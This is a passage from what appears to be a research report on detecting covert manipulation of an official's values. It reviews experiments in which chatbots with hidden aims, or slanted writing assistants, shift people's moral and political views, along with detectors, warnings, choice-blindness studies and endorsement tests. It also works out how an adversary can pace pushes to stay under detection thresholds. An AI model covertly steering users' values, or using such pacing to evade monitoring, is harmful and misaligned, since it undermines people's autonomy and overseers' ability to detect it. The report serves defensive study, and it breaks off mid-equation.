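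On data from a small water-treatment plant built for security research, the poisoning worked for four of ten attacks, and only after the researchers had shrunk the attacks to between about a third and 70% of their original size. Three of the four failed when the detector also modelled two related sensors. The fourth was small enough to go undetected without any poisoning, and a tighter threshold caught it.

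The likely reason is that the readings are physically related. If the reported water level falls when the inflow and pump readings indicate it should rise, the false reading can be detected, and a network trained to accept it starts to flag correct readings. Values are much more loosely related. An official who comes to care less about dissenters will probably also answer differently about protest and press freedom, which is a reason to ask about all of them, but those other answers won't necessarily change.

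### When values wander by themselves

So far we have assumed that only the adversary changes the official's values. Honest drift, in which the values change without manipulation, is a harder problem for the designers than noise. It accumulates just as manipulation does, and comparing answers with a fixed record measures both changes together.

The following calculation is original to this report. Suppose the official's values change by a random step each month, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the adversary adds a push of 0.1 points a month. In the best case for the designers, they can read her values without noise, and they know exactly where she started and the size and direction of the push they are looking for.

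After 100 months the push has moved her by 10 points. The variances of independent steps add up, so honest drift alone would give her total change a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100} \times 1 = 10$ points. The designers have to judge whether her total change came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on 10, when both have a standard deviation of 10 points.

The best way to do this follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result that Xie and colleagues also use as a starting point. For a given rate of false alarms, the test that misses least often is a threshold on the likelihood ratio. If $d_t$ is the change in month $t$, measured in the direction of the push, the logarithm of that ratio is

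$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} \left(0.1\,d_t - 0.005\right) = 0.1 \sum_{t=1}^{100} d_t \;-\; 0.5.$$

Only the sum of the monthly changes matters, and that sum is her distance from the fixed record. None of the readings in between adds anything. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, the threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations, or about 16.4 points. The chance of catching the manipulated official is then

$$P(Z > 1.645 - 1) = P(Z > 0.645) \approx 26\%,$$

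where $Z$ follows a standard bell curve.

So the best possible test misses the push about three times in four. If the designers don't know which way the adversary is pushing and must test for both directions, they detect it about 17% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time at the same false-alarm rate, they would have to wait more than 51 years, and by then it would have moved her 62 points, or most of the scale.

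Watching continuously doesn't solve the problem. Xie and colleagues illustrate the CUSUM with the same shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to see by looking at the data. In their example the alarm comes 60 observations after the change, which would be five years of monthly readings. The average wait at those settings is even longer, closer to 200 observations. Lowering the alarm level would have caught the change sooner, but it would also have produced a false alarm at observation 112, long before the change.

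Detection depends on the size of the push relative to the drift. With the same wandering and 5 points of noise in the final answer, the original campaign of 2 points a month moves the official by 24 points in a year. Drift and noise together have a standard deviation of about 6 points, so a 5% test against an exact fixed record detects the campaign 99% of the time. Small steps alone don't hide a push from a fixed record. The total push must also be no larger than roughly the change that honest drift would have produced over the same period.

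Small steps do still help him in one way. If he pushes by $m_1, m_2, \dots, m_T$ in successive months, and each month's honest step has standard deviation $\tau$, the power of the best test depends on

$$\frac{\sqrt{m_1^2 + m_2^2 + \dots + m_T^2}}{\tau}.$$

For a given total, the pushes stand out least from honest drift when they are all equal. Ten points in a single month would stand out by ten standard deviations, but spread evenly over 100 months they would stand out by only one. A designer should therefore keep the month-to-month comparison, even though it never catches the slow campaign, because together with the fixed record it forces the adversary to be slow.

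With the same margin of 5 percentage points as before, he could move her values by 3.6 points in 100 months without being detected. This figure grows with the square root of the time and in proportion to the drift in her values, so it would be about 11 points if they drifted by 3 points a month.

The assumption that values wander without limit may be too pessimistic. In the American panels that Kiley and Vaisey studied, most change looked like temporary variation around a fixed baseline. If something similar holds for officials, honest drift eventually stops spreading, and comparing answers with a fixed record becomes a better way to detect manipulation. Suppose the drift levels off at a standard deviation of 5 points, rather than the 10 that the random walk had reached. A lasting 10-point displacement would then be two standard deviations, and one exact reading would detect it 64% of the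 time. Without data on people in her position, the designers can't tell which pattern applies, and the check is much more useful if drift levels off.

### What a fixed record costs

Comparing answers with a fixed record flags every lasting change as suspicious, including changes for the better. Someone who thought in 1960 that homosexuality should be a crime, but had changed her mind by 1990, would then fail every monthly comparison with her 1960 answers. Most people would now say that the record needed correcting. The official who moves from 70 to 85 after reading a prisoner's memoir likewise crosses the 14-point threshold at once and stays beyond it for as long as she holds her new view.

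Kloft and Laskov note the same difficulty for detectors. Keeping every past data point slows the attacker greatly, but it also stops the detector from adjusting to legitimate changes, which is why it was allowed to learn in the first place. In their case the legitimate changes are shifts in web traffic, and an operator can usually find out what caused them. Finding out why a person has come to care more or less about dissenters is much harder.

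If the reference moves fast enough to follow an official's honest moral growth, a rule that uses only her answers can't detect an adversary who moves her at the same speed. Suppose the designers decide that nobody should face an inquiry for a change of 5 points a year, and let the reference follow her answers at up to that speed. The rule must then also pass an official whom an adversary moves by 5 points a year, since the two sets of answers can be identical. Over ten years, he can move her by 50 points, plus whatever the threshold allows.

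They could allow movement in one direction only, for example towards giving dissenters more weight. But then they would need a view about which values are better, and the check was attractive partly because it didn't need one. The rule would also allow manipulation by a foreign government that funds the dissenters and wants her at 100.

The remaining option is to keep the record fixed until an inquiry clears her, and then let somebody replace it. Most institutions would probably do this, and it is reasonable as long as they recognize that each replacement gives the adversary a new starting point. If he moves her by 15 points, waits for the inquiry to accept the change, and repeats this twice more, she ends up 45 points from her first answers, and no inquiry has considered a change of more than 15. The designers can at least keep the original record alongside the current one and report the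 total distance to every inquiry. The people conducting it would then know that she has moved 45 points since she took office, but they would still have to decide whether she had good reason to.

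## Relying on the target or an observer to notice

The official, or a deputy who has worked beside her for two years, might notice that someone is manipulating her. Either could report it well before a monthly questionnaire would detect it, and could identify the memo or conversation responsible. If people did this reliably, the rest of the scheme could be much simpler.

### Why slow changes are hard to see

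People judge what is normal partly from what they have seen lately. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed participants a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same thing happened with threatening faces and unethical requests. Warning participants about the effect or paying them to resist it didn't prevent it.

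The participants' standard behaved much like the moving average the designers might use as a reference point. A deputy who reads the official's decisions every week has the same problem. If harsh refusals become slightly more common each month, this month's will look ordinary beside last month's, and the deputy's idea of a harsh refusal may shift with them. But the experiments only concern how people sort what is in front of them, and nobody was trying to change what the participants cared about. A shifting standard is also often sensible. A doctor on a quiet night can reasonably worry about symptoms she would have ignored on a busy one.

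Small steps may also make it easier for people to accept their own misconduct. *The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) reports four multi-round experiments in which people cheated more when the opportunities grew gradually than when a large one came suddenly. The paper attributes this partly to moral disengagement, or finding reasons why a wrong act doesn't really count. Participants who had first been put in a cautious frame of mind were less prone to it, which is mildly encouraging for an official who is on her guard. But people who overclaim money presumably know that they are doing it, so small steps seem to weaken their objection to cheating even when they can see what is going on.

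Designers shouldn't rely on the experiment closest to the deputy's position. In *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) asked participants to catch cheats and reported that they objected less often when the cheating grew slowly. Harvard later found that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers and revoked her tenure in 2025. She has denied wrongdoing. In 2023, some of her collaborators started the Many Co-Authors project to record who had collected each joint paper's data and whether anyone could still check it. Misconduct in other papers doesn't show that this result is false, but the result deserves no weight without raw data or an independent replication, so the case for doubting the deputy has to rest on the other evidence.

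A deputy can compensate for a drifting standard by comparing the official's decisions this month with a file of those from the first year. This works for the same reason a fixed record works in a questionnaire, and it has the same drawback, since honest changes will stand out too.

### A chatbot that moved moral ratings

The experiments above involve gradual change but no persuader. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested a persuader and concluded that people didn't notice it. They recruited 53 people, mostly students in their early twenties, through the University of Hong Kong, and 47 returned for a follow-up about two weeks later.

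Each participant read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job poorly. They rated how immoral each one was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved. After each rating they talked to a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies, and then rated the same behaviour again. In four of the eight rounds they discussed the behaviour, and the researchers had told the chatbot to change the participant's rating without revealing that aim. In the other four they discussed a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

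The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's first rating was above 5 and for a stricter view if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot chose between the two at random.

| Condition | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Push towards leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
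| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

On the official's 0-to-100 scale, the immediate shifts would be about 16 points towards strictness and 6 towards leniency, either of which would be large for five minutes. At follow-up, both groups were still significantly away from where they had started, unlike the neutral group.

Ratings of punishment moved much less. Participants who had come to see an act as less immoral didn't significantly reduce the punishment they thought it deserved, and those pushed towards strictness increased it significantly only at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues note that they had told the chatbot to target immorality, and that punishment is a separate judgement. This is slightly encouraging for the designers, because a push aimed at one answer may leave a closely related answer unchanged, and a questionnaire that asks both could show the mismatch.

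### Whether the participants knew

Very little evidence supports the claim that participants were unaware of the chatbot's influence. Nobody asked them whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds. After each round they rated how much they liked the chatbot and how convincing it was, and the ratings for the persuasive and neutral versions didn't differ significantly. Teng and colleagues infer from this that the participants hadn't noticed the influence.

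But a person can like someone who is obviously arguing a case, and find the case convincing because it is well argued. It is also hard to know what participants meant when they rated a conversation about cats and dogs as convincing. With 53 people, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two were equal. Some participants may well have guessed, since they gave a rating, heard a series of considerations against it, and then rated the same act again.

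Participants could also have failed to notice at least two things: that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and that their own rating had changed. The experiment did not measure whether they noticed either one. An official who misses the persuasion may still notice the change when she sees her old answers.

### How much of the shift would have happened anyway

A more serious difficulty is that the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and regression to the mean would move ratings in the same direction. Answers contain measurement noise, so a group chosen for their high ratings will include some people whose ratings were high by luck. When the group answers again, its average will tend to fall even without persuasion. Low ratings will tend to rise for the same reason.

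The paper's main comparison doesn't protect against regression to the mean. In the persuasive conversations, the researchers counted any movement in the chatbot's direction as positive, but in the neutral ones they counted any rise as positive and any fall as negative. Someone who went from 8 to 7 would count as persuaded if the chatbot had argued for a lower score, but would pull the average down in a neutral conversation. Regression to the mean therefore adds to the score in the persuasive condition and largely cancels out in the neutral one.

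A rough calculation suggests that regression to the mean could account for around two-thirds of the lasting shift in each direction. The average first rating was about 6. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's experiment, the correlation between two rounds of dilemma ratings a week apart was 0.66. If the same correlation held here, ratings that began at 7.5 would fall to about 7.0 without any chatbot, and ratings that began at 3.2 would rise to about 4.2. The actual ratings after two weeks were 6.8 and 4.7. The true share might be much smaller or larger, because the dilemmas and participants were different in the two studies.

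Teng and colleagues address the problem in a supplementary analysis. They split the neutral rounds into those with first ratings above and below 5, and compared each group with the matching persuasive rounds. Ratings changed over the five-minute conversation in the persuasive rounds but not in the neutral ones. The difference was clear for the push towards strictness (p = 0.008) and only just significant for the push towards leniency (p = 0.045). This is reasonable evidence that the chatbot had an immediate effect.

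The two-week result is weaker. Between the second rating and the follow-up, the high ratings in the neutral rounds fell significantly, as regression to the mean predicts, while those in the persuasive rounds stayed about the same. The researchers read this as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But it also means the neutral group was catching up, so the part of the shift that only the chatbot can explain was shrinking. Comparing the matched groups from the first rating to the last would settle the matter, but the supplement doesn't report that comparison. The reported results don't support the abstract's claim that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks.

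A better experiment would choose the direction of the push at random, regardless of the first rating, and ask participants afterwards what they thought the chatbot was trying to do. For now, the study is good evidence that a short conversation can change a moral rating, modest evidence that the change lasts two weeks, and almost no evidence about whether people notice.

### Assistants that suggest the next sentence

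Experiments on writing assistants provide better evidence, because the researchers asked about bias more directly. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others used an assistant built on the language model GPT-3, which suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had set it to favour one side.

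People who wrote with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for it as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. An assistant that opposed social media shifted opinions against it by about the same amount. Both shifts were small, at around a fifth of a standard deviation, but the whole task took about six minutes.

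Few participants noticed the slant. When the assistant took a participant's own side, only 10% disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". When it took the other side, 30% disagreed, and more than half still agreed. The question is a little imprecise, because a suggestion can be reasonable without being balanced. The researchers also had to infer each participant's original opinion from a question they asked after the writing. Still, the gap is plausible, since people tend to look harder at arguments they dislike. It suggests that the official would be especially unlikely to notice manipulation that made a view she already held more extreme.

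The participants weren't much better at judging the assistant's effect on themselves. About a third of those whose view it supported thought it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about a fifth of those whose view it opposed.

### Warnings that something may be biased

If people don't notice manipulation by themselves, the obvious remedy is to tell them about it, which Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) tried in two preregistered experiments with biased writing assistants. The experiments had 2,582 participants (abstract in beSpacific, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*). They wrote about questions such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*), and their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position.

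Some participants received a warning before they wrote and others an explanation afterwards. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". Even people who accepted none of the suggested text shifted their views. According to a passage from the paper in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*, the messages failed to reduce the shift significantly, which leaves room for a small benefit. But the researchers had modelled the messages on ones in real AI products, so the result counts against any scheme that relies on a short disclaimer under the chat window.

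An experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* gave a more hopeful result on a simpler task. Participants sorted images by whether they had more dark or more light cells, with help from a simulated AI system that was wrong about one type of image. While they had its help, a warning about errors made almost no difference: they got that type wrong 32% of the time with the warning and 35% without it. In the second phase, without that help, the figures were 15% and 24%, compared with 6% for people who had worked unassisted from the start, so the warning removed about half of the excess errors.

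These participants, however, could use the warning by looking at the image again and counting. The official has nothing similar to count when a system tells her that a protest leader deserves less consideration than she thought.

### Warnings during the conversation

Warnings seem to help more when they are specific and are given while the person is being influenced. The strongest result is from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 488 Americans discussed a personal question, such as how to manage money, with a chatbot that had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering them towards risky decisions. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how true they thought a related statement was.

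About half of the participants saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply, saying that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small label under a reply marked any emotional, cognitive or social pressure in it. These participants could click on a reply to see which phrase was responsible, how it might be affecting them and what hidden aim it might serve.

Participants without the warnings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, and those with them moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%. This is a large effect by the standards of the field, and the estimate is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 16 points for the difference. The result counts against the view that people are helpless against a persuasive AI system.

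The shifts among warned participants varied widely around the average, though, with a standard deviation of 23 points. If they followed a bell curve, about a third of those participants still moved more than 14 points in the chatbot's direction, compared with about half of the unwarned ones. Some of that variation is measurement noise. Some warned participants may also have reported less change because they didn't want to look gullible after just learning that a machine was trying to change them.

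Two features of the design make the result hard to apply to the official. First, the labels were nearly always right because they came from the chatbot's own plan, in which it recorded the tactic it was about to use, and an adversary won't supply such a plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to get the same labels from the text alone, their classifier barely agreed with human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other, so the result depends on a kind of detector that they couldn't build. Second, every participant faced a manipulative chatbot. A warning that made people distrust all advice would have done just as well in this experiment, but an official who distrusted all advice would lose the honest advice too.

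Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested a more realistic arrangement with a detector that only read the conversation. Their 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that used a manipulative tactic in 10 of its 28 replies. In one, it praised a hotel that cost more than the alternative and had worse reviews. When the detector found something suspicious, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked and asked the participant to think again. One group could dismiss the message, and another had to type a reply before going on. Two more groups received a briefing beforehand instead, and a fifth had no help.

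People with no help followed 72% of the chatbot's steered suggestions, while those with the dismissable warning followed 54%. Only 13% of the group with the warning chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of the group without help. About a third of the dog's warnings came at replies that the researchers had scripted as harmless, so people can apparently benefit from a detector that often gives false alarms, at least within one session.

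None of the other three versions did significantly better than no help. Participants who had to type a reply followed 63% of the suggestions, and the two briefed groups followed about 60%. Each group had only 30 people, and the two kinds of live warning didn't differ significantly from each other, so these results don't show that making people stop and write is counterproductive. The study also had no group with an honest chatbot, so nobody knows how many of those suggestions people would have accepted anyway.

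Both experiments tested people once, against a chatbot that did not adapt to the warnings. An informed adversary would know about the warnings, and the official would see them for years and might well get used to them, as people do with computer security warnings.

### Noticing an influence and resisting it

In the AI Watchdog experiment, a dismissable warning led participants to follow fewer of the suggestions but, surprisingly, didn't make them more aware of manipulation, at least on the measures the researchers used. Participants could flag any reply they thought manipulative, and 80% never did. Those who received the warning hardly flagged more than those with no help, and afterwards they rated manipulation as no more present in the conversation.

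The flag may be a poor measure, because people have little reason to report something their cartoon dog has just barked at, but that wouldn't explain the ratings afterwards. Perhaps the interruption made people pause and compare the two hotels without forming any view about the chatbot's motives, in which case some protection doesn't depend on detection.

The opposite case, in which people notice the influence and go along with it, is better documented. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which participants recognised that an assistant was steering them and still often chose the product it promoted. They also cite five studies, with 7,286 participants, in which training helped people recognise emotional manipulation but didn't help them judge what was true unless a reminder about accuracy came with it. In the experiments on hidden aims, warned participants trusted the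 chatbot's intentions much less than unwarned ones did, but their willingness to act on its advice fell by less. They offered no resistance in about 40% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%.

People sometimes change their judgments even when they can see what is influencing them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces was more happy or more sad, saw an AI system's answer, and could then change their own. When the system disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time. That may be reasonable if they believed the system was good at the task. An official who knows that her adviser has persuaded her may likewise think she was right to change her mind.

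Resisting manipulation and noticing it matter to different parts of a scheme. If the official resists without noticing, her values are safe but nobody learns that an adversary is at work. An official who notices but fails to resist can still report the attempt, and the people who run the check can act on it even though her answers have already moved. A scheme should therefore make it easy to report a suspicion, but shouldn't treat a report as proof that she resisted. Asking her to explain her present answer won't settle whether she did, because people can give sincere reasons for choices they never made, an effect known as choice blindness.

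### What a report, or the lack of one, is worth

Suppose an adversary has manipulated 1% of officials. In a given year, a manipulated official has a 20% chance of reporting it, and 2% of the others report manipulation by mistake. These rates are guesses, but the 20% falls between the 10% and 30% who saw the slant in the writing experiment. A report would then raise the probability that an official has been manipulated from 1% to about 9%, which is enough to justify a closer look. A year without a report would lower it only to about 0.8%.

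So the official's suspicions are useful as an extra warning, but her confidence that nobody has influenced her is almost no evidence that she's right. The false-report rate matters as much as the detection rate, and the experiments provide little evidence about it. Jakesch and colleagues, for example, had no group with a balanced assistant, so they couldn't measure how often people see bias that isn't there. If 10% of unmanipulated officials made reports, a report would raise the probability of manipulation only to 2%.

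A deputy's reports would add more if his mistakes were independent of the official's, but they often won't be. If the same AI system summarises the news and drafts the papers that both of them read, it can shift their views in the same direction, and each will find the other's views reassuringly normal. The most useful observer is probably someone who knew the official's decisions well in her first year, has since worked elsewhere, and gets his information from other sources.

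## Asking whether the person endorses the change

Once a flag or a colleague's report starts an inquiry, somebody will ask the official whether she stands by her new answer. Suppose her answer has moved from 70 to 85 since she read the prisoner's memoir. She can say what the book taught her, has considered the objections, and is glad she changed her mind. This looks like learning, so it would be strange to call it damage.

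One advantage of reflective endorsement as a test is that investigators can use the official's own standards and don't need a theory of which values are correct. They can also accept honest moral growth as legitimate while still identifying changes that the person herself regards as harmful, such as a gambling habit the gambler hates. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that requirements for endorsement, disclosure and reversibility should be stricter the more power an AI system has over what people want.

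The less often manipulated people endorse their new values, the more strongly an endorsement counts as evidence against manipulation. Suppose the designers have ruled out measurement noise, and manipulation caused one in five of the lasting changes that reach an inquiry. If 90% of people who changed without manipulation endorse their new values but only 30% of manipulated people do, an endorsement lowers the probability of manipulation from 20% to about 8%, and a refusal to endorse raises it to about 64%. If manipulated people also endorse their new values 90% of the time, the probability stays at 20% whatever the decision-maker answers. An adversary who knows she will be asked would therefore try to make sure she endorses the change.

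### Frankfurt's account and the regress

The best-known version of the idea behind this test is in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have desires, and they also have desires about which desires should move them. Frankfurt describes two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and wants not to act on it, while the other is glad to have it. Both take the drug, but only the second acts on a desire he has made his own. On this account, the official's lower regard for dissenters is her own if she wants it to guide her decisions.

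A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, discuss people who enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or who dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves. They argue that nobody can tell welcome changes in a person's preferences from unwelcome ones without knowing that person's meta-preferences.

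But a desire about desires is still a desire, and it is unclear why it should have more authority than the others. If it needs approval from a third-level desire, that desire will need approval from a fourth, and so on. Frankfurt replied that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to a desire. He later compared this to checking a sum, where someone can reasonably stop once she has no doubt about the result.

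That may be a good account of when to stop reflecting, but it doesn't protect her from an adversary who changes her standards first. Suppose the official judges her treatment of dissenters partly by a belief that protest helps governments correct their mistakes. In spring, the adversary persuades her that most protest serves foreign interests. In autumn, her answer falls from 70 to 45, and when she reflects on it, the new answer fits her convictions. The inquiry could also ask about the new conviction, but the adversary could have started by changing whatever supports it. Ashton and Franklin concede that a system required to respect people's meta-preferences could try to change those first, and they leave open how easy that would be.

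The regress shows that endorsement can't be sufficient proof of honest change, but not that an adversary can rebuild a person's outlook from the bottom. Ashton and Franklin cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew for the view that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. The official's convictions also support one another, so an adversary may have to change several before her new answer seems natural to her. The designers can ask about some of these convictions in the monthly questionnaire.

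### Defending answers they never gave

Asking people whether they endorse a change also assumes that they know what they value and why. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden tested this assumption in 2005, in the first choice-blindness experiment. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph as though they had chosen it and asked them to explain their choice. They objected only 13% of the time, and many gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

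In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg applied the method to moral opinions. Participants filled in a survey, and the researchers secretly reversed some of their answers before asking about them. A later paper from the same laboratory reports that participants in this experiment and its follow-up accepted more than half of the reversed answers as their own.

The follow-up study took place during the final weeks of Sweden's 2010 general election campaign. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) asked 160 people how they intended to vote and how far they agreed with 12 statements about campaign issues, such as petrol tax. For 113 of them, the experimenter covered the original answers with a false set that favoured the other side. This changed an average of 6.8 answers per person, by an average of 36 points on a 100-point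 scale.

Participants then explained roughly four altered answers each and corrected only 22% of them. Nearly half of the participants corrected none. When the experimenter added up the answers with them, 92% accepted a total that contradicted their original position. Their voting intentions moved 16 points towards the false total, compared with under 2 points among the 47 people with unaltered answers.

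The 48% described in the paper as willing to consider changing sides include 12% who were undecided both before and after, and 6% who began undecided and then made up their minds. Only 10% crossed from one side to the other, and another 19% went from decided to undecided. The researchers also revealed the trick at the end of the session, so we can't tell from the experiment whether any of the change would have lasted.

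Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, recruited 150 people on the Lund campus and analysed results from 140. The participants rated 12 political statements on a tablet and then went over four of their answers with the experimenter. The software had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. Half of the participants only read the answers aloud, and the other half also explained them. All of them could change any answer that looked wrong, and they corrected 48% of the altered ones. The researchers repeated the experiment with 232 people, who corrected 50% of the altered answers.

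Participants rated the same statements a few minutes later and again after about a week. Combining both experiments, the answers that people had failed to correct moved towards the false position by roughly these amounts on a 100-point scale:

| What participants did with the altered answer | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Read it aloud | 20 points | 10 points |
| Read it aloud and gave reasons for it | 30 points | 20 points |

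A shift of 20 points would trigger the official's 14-point threshold. But these figures probably exaggerate the effect, because participants tended to correct the answers they felt strongly about, and the weaker opinions they let through may be easier to move. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is fairer, since the software picked which to alter at random. On that comparison, the altered answers moved about 12 or 13 points further within minutes. After a week, the difference was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

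The same problem weakens the finding about reasons. People who had to give reasons corrected about ten percentage points more of the altered answers in both experiments, so the ones they missed may have been weaker still. Across all altered answers, asking for reasons added only about 3 points to the shift, which could be chance. In the second experiment, people who talked longer about an answer they had accepted didn't shift further. This evidence that people persuade themselves by arguing is therefore weaker than the table suggests, though the idea is plausible and older research on role-playing supports it.

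Even so, an inquiry should be careful about how it asks. If its members hand the official a sheet with 45 on it and ask her to justify the number, they may strengthen her attachment to it, whether it came from manipulation or a typing error. They could also show her the earlier answers and ask her to argue for 70, although the Lund experiments didn't test that remedy. They also need to protect the file, because someone who can edit it may get her to defend an answer she never gave.

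### Whether people really miss the switch

Some participants may notice the alteration and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this with 41 people who picked the more beautiful of two photographs on a computer. Eight times, participants saw the photograph they had rejected and had to explain why they had chosen it. They objected to 56% of the swaps at the time, but identified 84% after the researchers told them that some photographs had been swapped. They rarely named a photograph that had not been swapped.

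Ten of the 41 participants had never objected, but they later identified nearly seven of the eight swaps on average. Most of them had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had gone along and given reasons anyway. Participants' pupils also widened when a swapped photograph appeared, even when they said nothing, which suggests surprise. In a second experiment with black-and-white faces, the 23 participants identified only 43% of the swaps afterwards, so some people do seem to miss swaps when the options are hard to remember.

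This seriously challenges the claim that people don't know their own choices, but it does little to help an inquiry. If people will knowingly defend a choice that isn't theirs to avoid awkwardness with a researcher, an official may do so in front of a panel that can suspend her. Photographs also differ from political opinions, and silent noticing doesn't easily explain why Strandberg and colleagues' participants gave different ratings a week later. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* suggests that some people who notice a switch change their minds.

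Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, consider that someone who defends an option she didn't choose may be mistaken about her choice, or may have switched to the new option without realising it. In the second case, she reports her present preference correctly. An official who had switched in this way would be sincere and accurate when she endorsed 45, even though a trick had changed her preference.

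### Who corrects the answers

The basic result has held up in several domains. *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports that 118 participants corrected 58% of the altered answers in a political survey. McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *I once was blind*, extended the method to religious attitudes in three studies. But *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites an experiment in which people noticed almost every alteration to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam.

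People are more likely to correct an altered answer when their opinion is extreme. In the experiment with 118 people, only extremity predicted correction, among several measures that included political awareness and commitment to the opinion. In Strandberg and colleagues' second experiment, people also corrected more when they were confident in that answer and when they did well on three short puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Political involvement made no clear difference in that experiment, nor did engagement or general certainty in the election experiment. An official's long career in politics is therefore little reassurance. If her scale worked like the ones in these surveys, her 70 would be slightly less extreme than the average answer Strandberg and colleagues collected.

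This shows that people can defend a view they didn't hold a few minutes earlier, often with sensible arguments, but not that others can change their deepest values at will. The participants were mostly young Swedes answering questions about policy, and in the later experiments they corrected about half of the altered answers. In the election experiment, about half of the people whom the false total didn't influence said their political identity or voting record outweighed it. The method also works by giving people false information about themselves, which is quite different from persuading someone who remembers what she used to think.

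### Asking before the change

If approval after a change is unreliable, the inquiry can use approval given before it. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) add preference-change preferences, which are preferences about how one's preferences form, to the meta-preferences described above. For example, someone might be happy to care more about her colleagues' opinions if this came from working with them, but not if it came from a drug in the coffee. Franklin and colleagues use these preferences to separate permissible change from manipulation.

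When the official takes office, she could write down which changes to her values she would accept, and by what means. She might accept any change that came from visiting prisons, reading court judgments or arguing with colleagues, but reject any change produced by a system that had chosen her papers to bring it about, even if she later welcomed it. Two years later, an inquiry could compare what happened with what she wrote.

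Such a statement ends the regress at the date she wrote it. Even if the adversary changes what she now thinks about manipulation, he can't change what she wrote before he arrived, provided somebody has kept it safe. As with any fixed record, though, her earlier opinion may have been worse than her current one.

Ashton and Franklin suggest asking again just before each influence, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. The official's system might tell her that the next set of briefings tends to make readers less sympathetic to protesters, and ask whether she wants to go on. This could work well with an honest system that can predict its own effects, but a hostile one would have no reason to warn her accurately.

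An adversary who could read her statement would use only the means it allows. If she has approved of reading court judgments, he can arrange for her to see mainly the ones in which protesters hurt somebody. Every judgment would be genuine, and she would be learning from a source she had chosen. Her statement should therefore cover who selects the material as well as what kind it is, and the inquiry needs a way to find out who selected it. Keswani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the changing moral choices in their kidney experiments. They distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, which requires knowing what caused each change.

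The earlier self isn't a neutral judge either. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes feminist and critical race scholars who don't take preferences at face value when people formed them under inequality, including preferences about obedience and speaking up for oneself. An official who trained in a service that punished disagreement might rule out the conversations that would help her see how that training shaped her preferences.

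Asking what the person would want under ideal conditions, with full information, no pressure and plenty of time, may not avoid the problem. Franklin and colleagues point out that the choice of those conditions is itself a meta-preference. Some people feel that their true values show when they are angry or in love, and for them calm reflection would give the wrong answer.

### Whose judgement should count

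Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the same difficulty mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, an AI system's actions can change the person as well as the world. Her cognitive state $\theta$ includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which scores what the system does. The same action can therefore get a high score from her later self and a very low one from her earlier self.

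Their simplest example is Bob, whom an AI system could turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him certain material. Bob as he is now scores this at −100. Once converted, he scores each further showing at +100. If inaction scores zero and each showing is judged by the Bob who exists at the time, then $T$ showings are worth

$$-100 + 100(T-1) = 100(T-2),$$

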